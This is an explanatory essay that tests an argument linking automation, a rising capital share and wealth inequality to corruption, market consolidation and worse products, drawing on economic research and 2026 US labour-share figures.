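# Automation, concentration of capital, and whether rising inequality leads to corruption and worse products

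## The argument and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines and software to do work that people did before. It has made economies richer since the Industrial Revolution, and for about as long people have argued over who gets the gains. One argument is that automation leads to political corruption and worse products. On this view, automation shifts income from workers to the people who own the machines. These owners grow richer than everyone else and use their money to influence laws in their favor. The laws then let a few firms take over each market, and without serious rivals, those firms let their products get worse.

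As a list of premises:

1. Automation raises the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets.
2. A higher capital share makes wealth more unequal.
3. More unequal wealth raises corruption, above all legislative capture, in which laws regularly serve a narrow group against the wider public.
4. Capture lets markets consolidate, so that the largest firms hold more of each market.
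5. Firms in consolidated markets sell worse products.

No author seems to defend all five steps in this order. Different authors defend different parts of the argument, and they disagree about the direction of causation.

### Who defends which part

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell defends premises 1 and 2, but only for a future in which AI and robots can do all work. He thinks that in the past, capital accumulation by the rich tended to correct itself because more machines made workers more valuable. *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, states premise 2 bluntly. It says that because few people own much capital, a rising capital share will "necessarily" increase inequality.

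In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey offered a mechanism for premise 3. Election campaigns cost more and more, so politicians rely more on rich donors and less on the average voter. Inequality increases this reliance because it widens the gap between what a top donor and an ordinary one can give.

Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, argues that AI's main function is to concentrate capital by replacing labour, and that the wealthy will gain more and more control over politics unless something stops them. He also expects firms to consolidate, even without a captured legislature, because those that replace their staff with the same vendor's AI lose whatever set them apart from competitors, and then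 merge or go under. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will raise material living standards, but he fears that people who depend on AI companies for basic needs will stop opposing them. This is close to the reverse of premise 5.

Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, starts with market power in a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate. He argues that firms gain it by winning technology races, that it makes wealth unequal, and that wealth brings political power. Automation is one of three contributing forces. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario he considers unlikely but disastrous. Early on, governments give AI companies a separate legal regime, then the companies absorb much of the economy and their market power becomes political power. The lawmakers act out of geopolitical rivalry and a need for growth, so nobody has to buy their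 support.

So no one in this group defends premise 5. Kurz complains mainly about high prices and low output, and he accepts that a dominant firm may sell expensive goods of high quality. The disagreement about order also matters, because if market power comes first and inequality follows, very rich elites and concentrated markets would appear together even if premises 3 and 4 were both false.

### Income, capital and wealth

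Labour is mental or physical human effort that produces something of value. In premise 1, capital means everything else that goes into production, such as the chairs and scissors in a barber shop or the robots in a factory. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers.

Suppose a barber shop earns £1,000 a week after paying for shampoo and electricity. The barbers get £700 and the owner gets £300, so the capital share is 30%, which is within the 20 to 40% range that Trammell gives for rich countries over their history. If the owner also cuts hair, part of her £300 is really a wage, but nobody can observe how much. If she spends £50 a week replacing worn-out chairs, the share after depreciation is 250 out of 950, or about 26%. National accounts also count the value of living in a house you own as capital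 income, though it doesn't involve machines displacing workers. Kurz would split the owner's income into an ordinary return on her equipment and any monopoly profit she makes as the only barber in town. Two economists can therefore report different capital shares for the same country without either making a mistake.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is the percentage change in capital per worker that goes with a 1% change in the wage relative to the return on capital. If capital per worker rises by 1%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by about (1 − 1/σ)%. The ratio falls by about 1% if σ is 0.5, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises by about 0.5% if σ is 2. Accumulating capital therefore raises capital's share of income when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1.

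Trammell uses hammers to illustrate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. People have two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and a glut of hammers makes hammers cheap and labor expensive. Robots that can swing their own hammers are a different sort of capital, because additional robots stay useful without additional workers.

Income inequality is how much people differ in what they receive in a year, and wealth inequality is how much they differ in what they own after debts. A newly qualified surgeon may have a large salary and larger debts, while a retired couple with a small pension may own a valuable house outright. Wealth is more unequal than income everywhere both have been measured, but one kind of inequality can change without the other.

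The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of inequality in both income and wealth. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between all possible pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average amount. If ten friends have £10 between them and one friend holds all of it, the coefficient is 0.9, and it gets closer to 1 as the group grows. Trammell puts the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth.

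### Corruption, lawful influence and capture

Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, such as embezzling public money or taking a bribe to move a passport application up the pile. Lawful influence is legal spending to affect policy, such as donating to a campaign or hiring a lobbyist to argue against licences for rival taxi firms. Legislative capture is a condition in which a legislature consistently favours a private interest, as when a town council writes parking rules year after year that suit the owner of the only garage and inconvenience everyone else. Unlike the first two, capture is not an action, and it can result from bribery, lobbying, or neither.

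Scholars disagree about all three words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives counterexamples to the standard definition of corruption, including a gambler who bribes a boxer to lose, which involves no public office, and a police officer who fabricates evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, which involves no private gain. It also treats corruption as a moral category, not a legal one. Until 1977, American companies could lawfully bribe foreign officials to win contracts, and it would be odd to conclude that those bribes were not corrupt. The narrow definition is still used mostly because it is the one that people who compile statistics can work with.

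The easiest case is a builder who pays an inspector for a permit. This is corruption on any definition, but it is not legislative capture, because the building code doesn't change. Hellman and Kaufmann make the same distinction in *State Capture in Transition*, a statement to South Africa's public inquiry into state capture. They call it administrative corruption when someone pays an official to change how a law applies, and state capture when someone pays to shape the law itself. The size of the bribe and the rank of the person who takes it don't affect the classification, so a fortune paid to a minister to exempt one large company from a rule is still administrative corruption.

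*Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) uses a 1999 survey of firms in the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia to measure the consequences of this distinction. Firms that paid administrative bribes got no particular advantage from them, but firms that bought laws, or had influence without paying, did benefit. Large old firms with ties to the state tended to have inherited their influence, and newer firms bought laws to compete with them. This last finding fits poorly with premise 3, in which the buyers are the people with the most money.

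The permit case shows a gap between premises 3 and 4 of the five-step argument. Evidence that inequality raises everyday bribery would support premise 3, which uses the word "corruption", but premise 4 depends on captured laws. The gap is wide enough to matter, though it is only partial, because a bribed inspector might refuse permits to a rival builder and so help one firm dominate a town.

A harder case is when a company legally donates to a candidate who, once in office, votes the way the company hoped. American law is now very clear that, without a deal, the donation and the vote are lawful influence. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, six to three, limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The majority held that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid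 pro quo corruption, meaning contributions in exchange for official action, or its appearance. Influence, access and gratitude do not count as quid pro quo.

In a dissent excerpted by Ballotpedia, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the ruling would bring back actual deals. She wrote that a donor can now give a party up to $500,000 to cover a candidate's bills, but only $7,000 to the candidate directly.

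Several theorists would call the donation corrupt even with no deal. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, uses the case of Charles Keating, a property developer who gave generously to five US senators' campaigns and then asked them to hold off a regulator. Thompson considers it corrupt for officials to act under conditions that tend to create improper influence, whatever their motives. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that candidates depend on a small group of funders before the public gets to vote, and that this corrupts the system even if every politician in it is a good person. *Legal Corruption* (Kaufmann and Vicente, 2011) models legal and illegal corruption as alternative outcomes that depend partly on how equal a society is. If the model is right, rising inequality might change the form corruption takes as well as its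 amount.

These disputes are partly about the meaning of a word. The factual question is whether the money changed the vote. One donation followed by one vote can't settle that, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Even if the money did change the vote, a single vote isn't capture, which requires a regular pattern that goes against the wider public.

In the last case no money changes hands. A regulator works with an industry for years and sincerely adopts its view of what good rules look like. This is usually called cultural capture, a name James Kwak (2014) gave it in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. The Georgetown law article *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains that personal and professional ties create trust, and officials begin to see an industry through the people they know in it. Kwak adds that people more often fit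 their beliefs to their actions than the other way round, so an official who keeps granting an industry's requests may end up believing in them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist whom Carpenter and Moss quote in their book on regulatory capture said much the same of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling.

The sincere regulator is not corrupt under the standard definition, since there is no private gain. Whether the regulator is captured depends on whether the rules hurt the public, because the industry may be right, and on how the regulator came to the industry's view. Carpenter and Moss's definition, reprinted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" through the industry's intent and action. It would not cover an official who reached the industry's view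 unaided. Legislative capture in the broader sense does not require such intent, and legislators can absorb a view socially as easily as regulators can.

This affects how corruption is measured. Perceived-corruption indexes, such as the Corruption Perceptions Index and the World Bank's Control of Corruption, score countries using surveys of experts and businesses, so they reflect opinions more than observed cases. Hellman and Kaufmann report that a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries showed rich countries generally low on bribery but much higher on state capture, including almost legal forms of it. Such a country will look clean on an index if the respondents think mainly of bribes.

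### Markets and products

Consolidation is a rise in the share of a market held by its largest firms, through mergers or growth, as when three of a town's four pharmacies become one company. Market power is a firm's ability to raise its price or cut its quality without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. The two often occur together, but either can exist without the other. The only petrol station on a long desert road has a lot of market power despite its tiny share of national sales, and two of a city's two hundred bakeries can merge without gaining any.

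Product quality means features that all buyers would prefer at the same price, such as safety, durability, accuracy and service. A kettle that doesn't leak is better than one that does, but color doesn't count as quality because buyers differ on it. "Worse" in premise 5 can mean worse than last year or worse than the product would have been with more competition. Phones could improve every year and still be worse in the second sense, which is the one most of the serious economic claims are about.

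Countries also differ in how firms, workers and the state deal with each other, which may affect several links in the argument at once. In a liberal market economy such as the United States, they deal with each other mostly through market contracts, and a machinist typically settles pay with the employer. In a coordinated market economy such as Germany, the machinist's pay is more likely to be set in negotiations between a union and an employers' association.

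### How a chain weakens

Unlike quantities can be compared by measuring each in standard deviations, its typical spread from case to case. If each of the five links passes on half of a change, a rise of one standard deviation in automation becomes a rise of half a standard deviation in the capital share, a quarter in wealth inequality, an eighth in capture, a sixteenth in consolidation and a thirty-second, or about 3%, in product quality. If each link passed on 90%, about 59% of the change would reach product quality. A long chain can therefore still have a large effect, but only if every link is strong.

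Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For the whole argument to have an even chance of holding, each premise would need to be about 87% likely. If each premise is 70% likely and passes on half of the effect when true but none when false, the expected effect at the end of the chain is about 0.5% of the initial one.

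These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The 17% figure also assumes that the premises are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, say because weak government contributes to several of them, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 70%. And 17% would be the chance that this particular chain is sound, not the chance that automation makes products worse, which can happen more directly, as when a company replaces its telephone staff with a bad chatbot. Nor does a weak early premise undermine a strong later one, so a competition authority can act on premise 5 without taking a view on automation.

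### Three meanings of "leads to"

People who say that inequality leads to corruption may mean that it always does (inequality is sufficient for corruption), that corruption occurs only where there is inequality (inequality is necessary), or that inequality makes corruption more likely (it is a contributing cause).

A flat battery is sufficient to turn a phone off but not necessary, because the phone also has a power button. A ticket is necessary to win a lottery but not sufficient, because a ticket almost never wins the lottery. Wet roads are neither sufficient nor necessary for car crashes, but they still cause some.

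A single very unequal country with honest government would disprove the claim that inequality always leads to corruption, and a single fairly equal country with rampant bribery would disprove the claim that corruption requires inequality. Neither country would disprove the claim that inequality makes corruption more likely, because that claim is about rates. If twelve of twenty unequal countries were corrupt, and six of twenty equal ones, there would be eight cases of inequality without corruption and six of corruption without inequality, but corruption would still be twice as common in the unequal countries.

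Even then, inequality might not be the cause of the higher rate, since poverty could cause both. Researchers who can't run experiments often look for an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. For example, comparing the pay of people who attend evening classes with that of people who don't won't show whether the classes raise pay, because keener people sign up. But if a college assigns places by lottery, the draw changes who attends and affects pay only through attendance. No lottery assigns levels of inequality, so researchers use substitutes, and much of the argument over premise 3 is about whether those are good enough.

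"Makes more likely" has another weakness when claims form a chain. If A always leads to B and B always leads to C, then A always leads to C, but this inference can fail when each cause only makes the next more likely. For example, inequality might raise corruption only by increasing bribes for permits, while corruption might raise consolidation only when somebody buys a law. Premises 3 and 4 would then both be true on average, but inequality would not consolidate markets through corruption.

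## How automation moves income from labour to capital

A farm that buys a fifth tractor is accumulating capital, adding more of a tool that its workers already use. If it instead buys a machine that picks the fruit its workers used to pick by hand, that is automation in the strict sense, because the machine takes over a job. These two kinds of investment can push capital's share of income in opposite directions, and much of the disagreement over premise 1 comes from treating them as the same thing.

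### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that much of the research on automation now uses. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If people do 60 and machines do 40, labour gets 60% of income and capital gets 40%.

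Now somebody invents machines that can do ten more of the tasks. People are left with 50, and the labour share drops to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. It can happen without the owners saving more, and even in an economy where adding more of the old machines would lower the capital share.

Firms only switch because the machines are cheaper, and the saving makes the economy more productive (the productivity effect). If machines do the ten tasks for 30% less, and those tasks make up a tenth of all costs, total costs fall by 3%, so the same people and machines produce about 3% more. Some of the extra spending goes to tasks that people still do, which raises wages.

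The average wage is the labour share times output per worker. In the example, workers get 50% of 103 instead of 60% of 100, so wages fall by about 14%. Output would have to rise by 20% to keep wages level. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they are good enough to replace people but not to raise output much. Self-checkout tills are one of their examples.

The 14% loss assumes that the stock of machines stays fixed, but it won't. Automation raises demand for machines, so they earn more and investors build more of them. If investors keep building until the return on a machine falls back to its old level, owners earn no more per machine than before, so the cost savings must go to someone else. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of worker, wages end up higher than they started, though the labour share stays at 50%.

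New tasks for people move income back towards labour. X-rays created work for radiographers, for example, and smartphones created work for app developers. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and automation takes over ten, leaving them with 50. If ten new tasks then appear and people do all of them, people do 60 of 110 tasks, or about 55%. It would take 25 new tasks to bring their share back to 60%.

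*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimates how much automation reduced the demand for labour in the United States and how much new tasks increased it. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by roughly 0.5% a year and new tasks added about as much back. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7% a year and new tasks added back only 0.35%. The estimates are based on changes in labour's share of income within each industry, so they could also include the effects of anything else that lowered that share, such as weaker unions.

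The example also assumes that spending on each task never changes. If people want roughly fixed amounts of everything, automating a task makes it cheaper, so it takes up less of their budget and the money moves to tasks that still need workers. In farming, machines took over most of the work, food became a smaller part of household spending, and income moved to services. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Because of it, a wave of automation can lower the labour share and later partly reverse that fall.

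### How much of the change in wages automation explains

The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (*Econometrica*, 2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and country of birth, and compared how the groups' wages changed between 1980 and 2016. They found that 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure came from relative wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

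Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022, *Supplement*) calculated a group's exposure to automation in each industry by multiplying three numbers: the share of its wages the group earned there, how likely it was to do routine jobs relative to other workers there, and the percentage fall in the industry's labour share. If a group earned half its wages in an industry whose labour share fell by 20%, and was 1.5 times as likely as other workers there to do routine jobs, its exposure from that industry would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 20%, or 15%.

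This is strong evidence that automation changed how pay is distributed among workers, but weaker evidence for premise 1. The 50 to 70% refers to pay gaps between groups of workers. A machine that lowers a typist's wage while raising her manager's can widen those gaps without giving capital a larger share. The calculation also uses the fall in each industry's labour share as an input, so it can't independently show what caused that fall.

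Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to rule out other causes. One version of their measure counts only the part of each industry's decline in labour share that they attribute to automation. They also measured each group's exposure to falling labour shares in general, whether or not the group did routine work. The logic is that a firm that raises its prices reduces labour's share for all its workers, while a robot mainly hurts the people whose job it does. They concluded that the measure captures automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring, and that market power and the decline of unions played no major role in wage inequality. The reasoning is weaker for unions than for market power, since routine workers may also have had the most to lose from the decline of unions.

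### Lower share, higher wages

Automation can raise wages even as it reduces labour's share of income. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) proved that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. More automation lowers labour's share, and it raises wages when the share is above that level but reduces them when it is below.

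A textbook formula shows why wages can rise and then fall as automation increases capital's share of income. Let output per worker be k^α, where k is capital per worker, in units chosen so that one unit of capital per worker yields one unit of output, and α is the capital share. The wage is then (1 − α)k^α. When k is 10, a labour share of 60% gives a wage of 1.51, a share of 43% gives 1.60, and a share of 20% gives 1.26. When capital is plentiful, automation at first raises output by a larger proportion than it reduces labour's share, so wages rise. Past some point the share falls proportionally faster than output grows, and wages fall.

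Using data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their proof assumes competition, so it applies less well if some of the income that shifted from workers became monopoly profit.

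If this is right, a common complaint about automation fails, but premise 1 is unaffected because it concerns shares of income, not living standards. The owners' share can rise even while everyone gets richer.

Wages rise as long as output per worker grows faster, in percentage terms, than the labour share shrinks. With productivity growing 2% a year, a labour share of 60% could shrink by nearly 1.2 percentage points in a year before wages started to fall. After twenty years at that rate, the labour share would be about 40% and wages would be no higher than at the start.

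### What happens when owners simply accumulate more

The effect of the extra tractors on the split of income between capital and labour depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. If capital per worker, K/L, grows by some factor, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by that factor raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ.

If capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.667. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves the ratio to 0.333 and capital's share falls to 25%. When σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the same doubling multiplies the ratio by 1.41, to 0.943, and capital's share rises to about 48.5%. The table includes other values and the formula's implications for wages.

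| σ | Capital share after one doubling | Change in wages after one doubling | Capital share after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | +56% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | +32% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 43% | +26% | 73% |
| 2 | 48.5% | +17% | 96% |
| infinite | 57% | none | 99.9% |

Accumulation never lowers wages in the table. Even at σ = 2, where owners gain far more than workers, workers end up 17% better off. At σ = 0.5, with initial output of 100, total capital income falls from 40 to about 31 because the return on each machine drops by more than half. An owner who buys another machine still gains, but mostly at the expense of other owners.

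The column for ten doublings is also puzzling, because capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, yet the capital share has neither fallen close to zero nor risen close to 100%. The usual explanation is that inventions have mostly made workers more productive, as if there were more of them, so capital has not become much more abundant relative to what workers can use. When labour limits production, it is expensive, so inventors have a reason to find ways to use less of it.

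### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that capital accumulation by the rich tends to raise inequality indefinitely unless a war or some other shock interrupts it. Accumulation can do this by raising capital's share of income only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Piketty thought it had been for centuries.

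Trammell, writing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, disagrees, arguing that the rough stability of the capital share would be a coincidence if capital and labour had been easy to substitute. If people need both, spending on them grows in step, as it does for left and right shoes. Direct estimates also suggest that the two are hard to substitute. Oberfield and Raval (2021) used data on individual factories to estimate a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Bentolila and Saint-Paul (2003) found that among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tended to have smaller capital shares. Knoblach and colleagues (2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, and the finding that capital does not easily replace labour held up well, at least for the United States.

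Trammell and Patel also cite the fairly steady growth of the leading economies as evidence that machines still need people. If machines could already do without people, factories could in effect build more factories, and each technical advance would permanently speed up growth.

Piketty's evidence is that in the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share dipped. Halving capital per worker would raise the share from 40% to 57% if σ were 0.5 and lower it to about 32% if σ were 2, so the dip fits his view. But two countries rebuilding after wars are a poor test, and governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. The economist Matthew Rognlie, whom Trammell and Patel cite, disputed the dip itself. After he accounted for depreciation and the prices of capital goods, and left out housing, the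 capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman provide better evidence for a high σ than Piketty does. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), they found that labour shares fell more in countries where investment goods such as computers got cheaper faster. They estimated σ at about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the global decline to cheaper capital. Their estimate conflicts with most others, possibly because cheap computers took over new tasks as well as adding to the stock of old machines. A measure of substitution would then include some automation in the strict sense.

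Trammell and Patel seem to me too confident about some details but right about the main point. Oberfield and Raval conclude from it that faster capital accumulation can't explain the fall in labour's share in American manufacturing, because with σ below 1 it should have raised that share. This matters for premise 1. If machines lowered the share, they did it by taking over tasks.

### What changes under full automation

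Trammell and Patel think that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, will rise above 1 once AI and robots can make everything people want, or a close substitute for it. Workers would no longer be a bottleneck, and the capital share would approach 100%. They doubt that governments could prevent this by steering research towards tools that help workers, because if a machine that fully replaces a person can be built at some price, somebody will eventually find it profitable to build one as long as wages keep growing.

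In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and raise the share to 50%, 60% or 70%. He argues that it would reach 100% only if capital and labour were perfect substitutes or capital grew without limit.

Perfect substitution between robots and people wouldn't by itself drive labour's share of income to zero, as the last row of the table shows. The wage couldn't rise above the cost of a robot, but labour's share would still depend on how many robots there were. The dispute is therefore about whether capital would keep growing forever.

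Albrecht objects that investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year that he thinks savers want for waiting. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level, and so could faster progress in AI, which makes existing hardware obsolete sooner. In a passage on taxes, Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run AI, lose 30% of their value a year, against an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10% for capital in general. Investors will keep adding machines that lose 30% a year only if each dollar invested keeps earning 33 to 35 cents a year, compared with 8 to 15 cents for machines that lose 5 to 10%.

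This is a good objection to the claim that capital's share of income will reach 100%, but premise 1 doesn't require that. A share of 70% would be far outside the historical range, and Albrecht and his opponents agree that the share would rise.

### The American figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a quarterly labour share for businesses outside farming that goes back to 1947. In December the bureau put the share for the third quarter of 2026 at 52.7%, revised from the 53.0% it published in November. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) described the November figure as the lowest on record. The bureau had earlier published 52.8% for the second quarter, then the lowest in the series, but that figure is out of date because government statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2021 at the end of September. The second-quarter share must have been revised up to at least 53.0%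 for the November figure to be the lowest on record.

On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, according to Commerce Department data that the Main Street Independent (2026) reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with workers' share below half.

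The 52.7% and 49.6% figures differ because they count different things. The bureau's measure covers about three quarters of the economy, leaves out government and owner-occupied housing, and includes an estimated wage for the self-employed. The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay as labour income. Neither subtracts depreciation, so labour's share can fall without owners getting richer when firms buy equipment that wears out quickly.

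But the bureau found that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations grew 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, while labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. Across nonfarm business, real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, less than a third of the 2.4% rise in output per hour.

### Is automation the cause?

Although the record lows came during an AI boom, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind them largely predate it (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). He attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slow hiring by firms that had taken on too many people after the pandemic. His view weakens the case for blaming AI. It is less of a problem for premise 1, which also covers ordinary automation, although slow hiring is not automation.

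Some of the drop in the labour share in the spring of 2026 probably came from rising prices rather than automation. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), the US economy grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars but only 1.5% after inflation, so output prices rose at about 6.4%. Labour cost per unit rose by less than 2% on every estimate the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published. Profits increased by $400.9 billion, after a $74.4 billion increase the quarter before. Prices rising faster than pay would lower the labour share even without new technology, and the effect should fade if pay catches up.

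The third quarter looks more like automation. Output per hour grew at a 4.9% annual rate and labour cost per unit fell. But productivity figures fluctuate from quarter to quarter, and the third-quarter figure had already changed from 3.6% to 4.9% in a month.

Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital at nonfinancial corporations rose around the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Axios, 2026). This is evidence against capital accumulation alone as the explanation for labour's falling share, because accumulation should push returns down. Returns could have risen because machines took over tasks, firms gained market power, or workers lost bargaining power, and the finding doesn't show which. Axios notes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly since the pandemic.

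The decline also started long before the pandemic. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, attributes it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other forces. If weaker unions were the only cause, firms would have had less reason to automate, because workers had become cheaper. Karabarbounis and Neiman found falling labour shares in 42 of the 59 countries for which they had at least 15 years of data, and American labour law can't explain the declines outside the United States.

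Trade is also a weak explanation for the fall in labour's share across countries. In the simplest theory, when a rich country sends its labour-intensive work to a poor one, labour's share should fall in the rich country and rise in the poor one, but it fell in China and India as well. Trade may still have mattered within the United States. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, found that offshoring of the labour-intensive parts of the supply chain was the leading candidate to explain the US decline.

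The same study found that about a third of the decline in the published American figure came from the way statisticians estimate the wages of the self-employed, so the true fall is smaller than the published one. Housing is a serious alternative explanation in some data. Rognlie found that it accounts for the long-run rise in the American capital share after depreciation. But it can't explain much of the record low in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

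Labour's share of income can also fall when sales shift to "superstar" firms. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and four co-authors, argues that the most productive firms in each industry have won a growing share of sales and spend relatively little of their revenue on workers. Suppose small firms pay 70% of their income to labour and a giant pays 40%. If the giant's market share grows from 20% to 50%, the industry's labour share falls from 64% to 55%, even though each firm still pays labour the same share of its income.

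Autor and his co-authors found that most of the decline in the American labour share came from sales shifting to firms with low labour shares, rather than from a fall at the typical firm. If automation were spreading evenly through the economy, the typical firm's labour share should have fallen too. The labour share also fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated.

But the two explanations overlap. Software and robots cost a lot to set up and little to reuse, so large firms gain more from them, and a firm may become a superstar because it automated first. Daco expects the gains from AI to go first to a few large firms too. He notes that in the 1990s cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages followed, but nothing guarantees that the same will happen on the same timetable with AI. If automation creates superstar firms, the evidence on them supports premise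 1. If they grew for other reasons, concentration came before the higher capital share, the reverse of the order in the five-step argument.

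## When a larger capital share makes wealth more unequal

A higher capital share makes incomes more unequal only to the extent that few people own the capital. If every household owned an equal stake in every company, all households would receive the same profits while their wages still differed, so a shift from wages to profits would narrow the income gaps between them.

A formula shows how much ownership matters. The Gini coefficient for income is

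G = (capital share × C_K) + (labour share × C_L)

C_K and C_L are concentration coefficients, which economists calculate like Gini coefficients, except that they rank people by total income. C_K is 0 if everyone receives the same amount of capital income, and close to 1 if the person with the highest income receives all of it.

Suppose C_K is 0.8 and C_L is 0.35. With a capital share of 40%, G is 0.32 + 0.21, or 0.53. If the capital share rises to 50%, G rises to 0.575. Suppose instead that more people own capital, so that C_K is 0.4. The same rise in the capital share then increases G only from 0.37 to 0.375. If C_K were below 0.35, the rise would reduce inequality.

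IPPR estimated that jobs which machines could technically do pay about a third of all British wages, or £290 billion a year. In the extreme case where all of that became capital income, a capital share of 40% would rise to 60%. G would then rise from 0.53 to 0.62 under narrow ownership, but only from 0.37 to 0.38 under broad ownership.

A larger capital share should widen wealth gaps less when it comes from higher rents and house values than when it comes from higher profits, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property and own about 1% of shares. Much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and firms' markups, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026).

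In practice, this formula covers only a small part of premise 2. According to *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), the 1% of Americans with the highest incomes received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labour income in 1980. Each extra point on the capital share would therefore have raised the group's share of total income by 0.07 points, and a ten-point rise would have raised it by 0.7. The group's share actually rose by ten points, from 10% to 20%, between 1980 and 2012. Higher pay explains some of that, but capital income accounts for 30% to 70% of income growth at the very top, depending on the data. Most of that growth in capital income probably came from a change in who owns capital.

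### Why large fortunes grow faster

Wealth becomes more unequal when large fortunes grow faster than small ones. Suppose a family with $1 million earns 4% a year on it and spends half of that, so its wealth grows by 2% a year. A family with $1 billion earns 6% and spends a sixth of that, so its wealth grows by 5%. The second family starts out 1,000 times as rich as the first and is about 4,300 times as rich after fifty years.

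The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their investments. Saving rates rise all the way up the income scale, so poor people's need to spend on necessities can't be the only reason for the difference in saving. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. A good fund manager costs much the same whether the fund is large or small, so the cost is a smaller share of a large fund.

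Unequal access to private firms widens the gap in returns. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. For example, a billion-dollar fund can send experts to inspect a secret algorithm, which a pension saver can't do.

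A higher capital share adds to this by sending more of the national income to the people who save the most. The economist Nicholas Kaldor built a model on this difference in saving in 1955, and in 1962 Luigi Pasinetti pointed out that workers save too, and so own part of the capital and receive part of the profits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) applies both ideas to automation. Pasinetti's point is a reason premise 2 might not hold, but only while workers have wages to save from.

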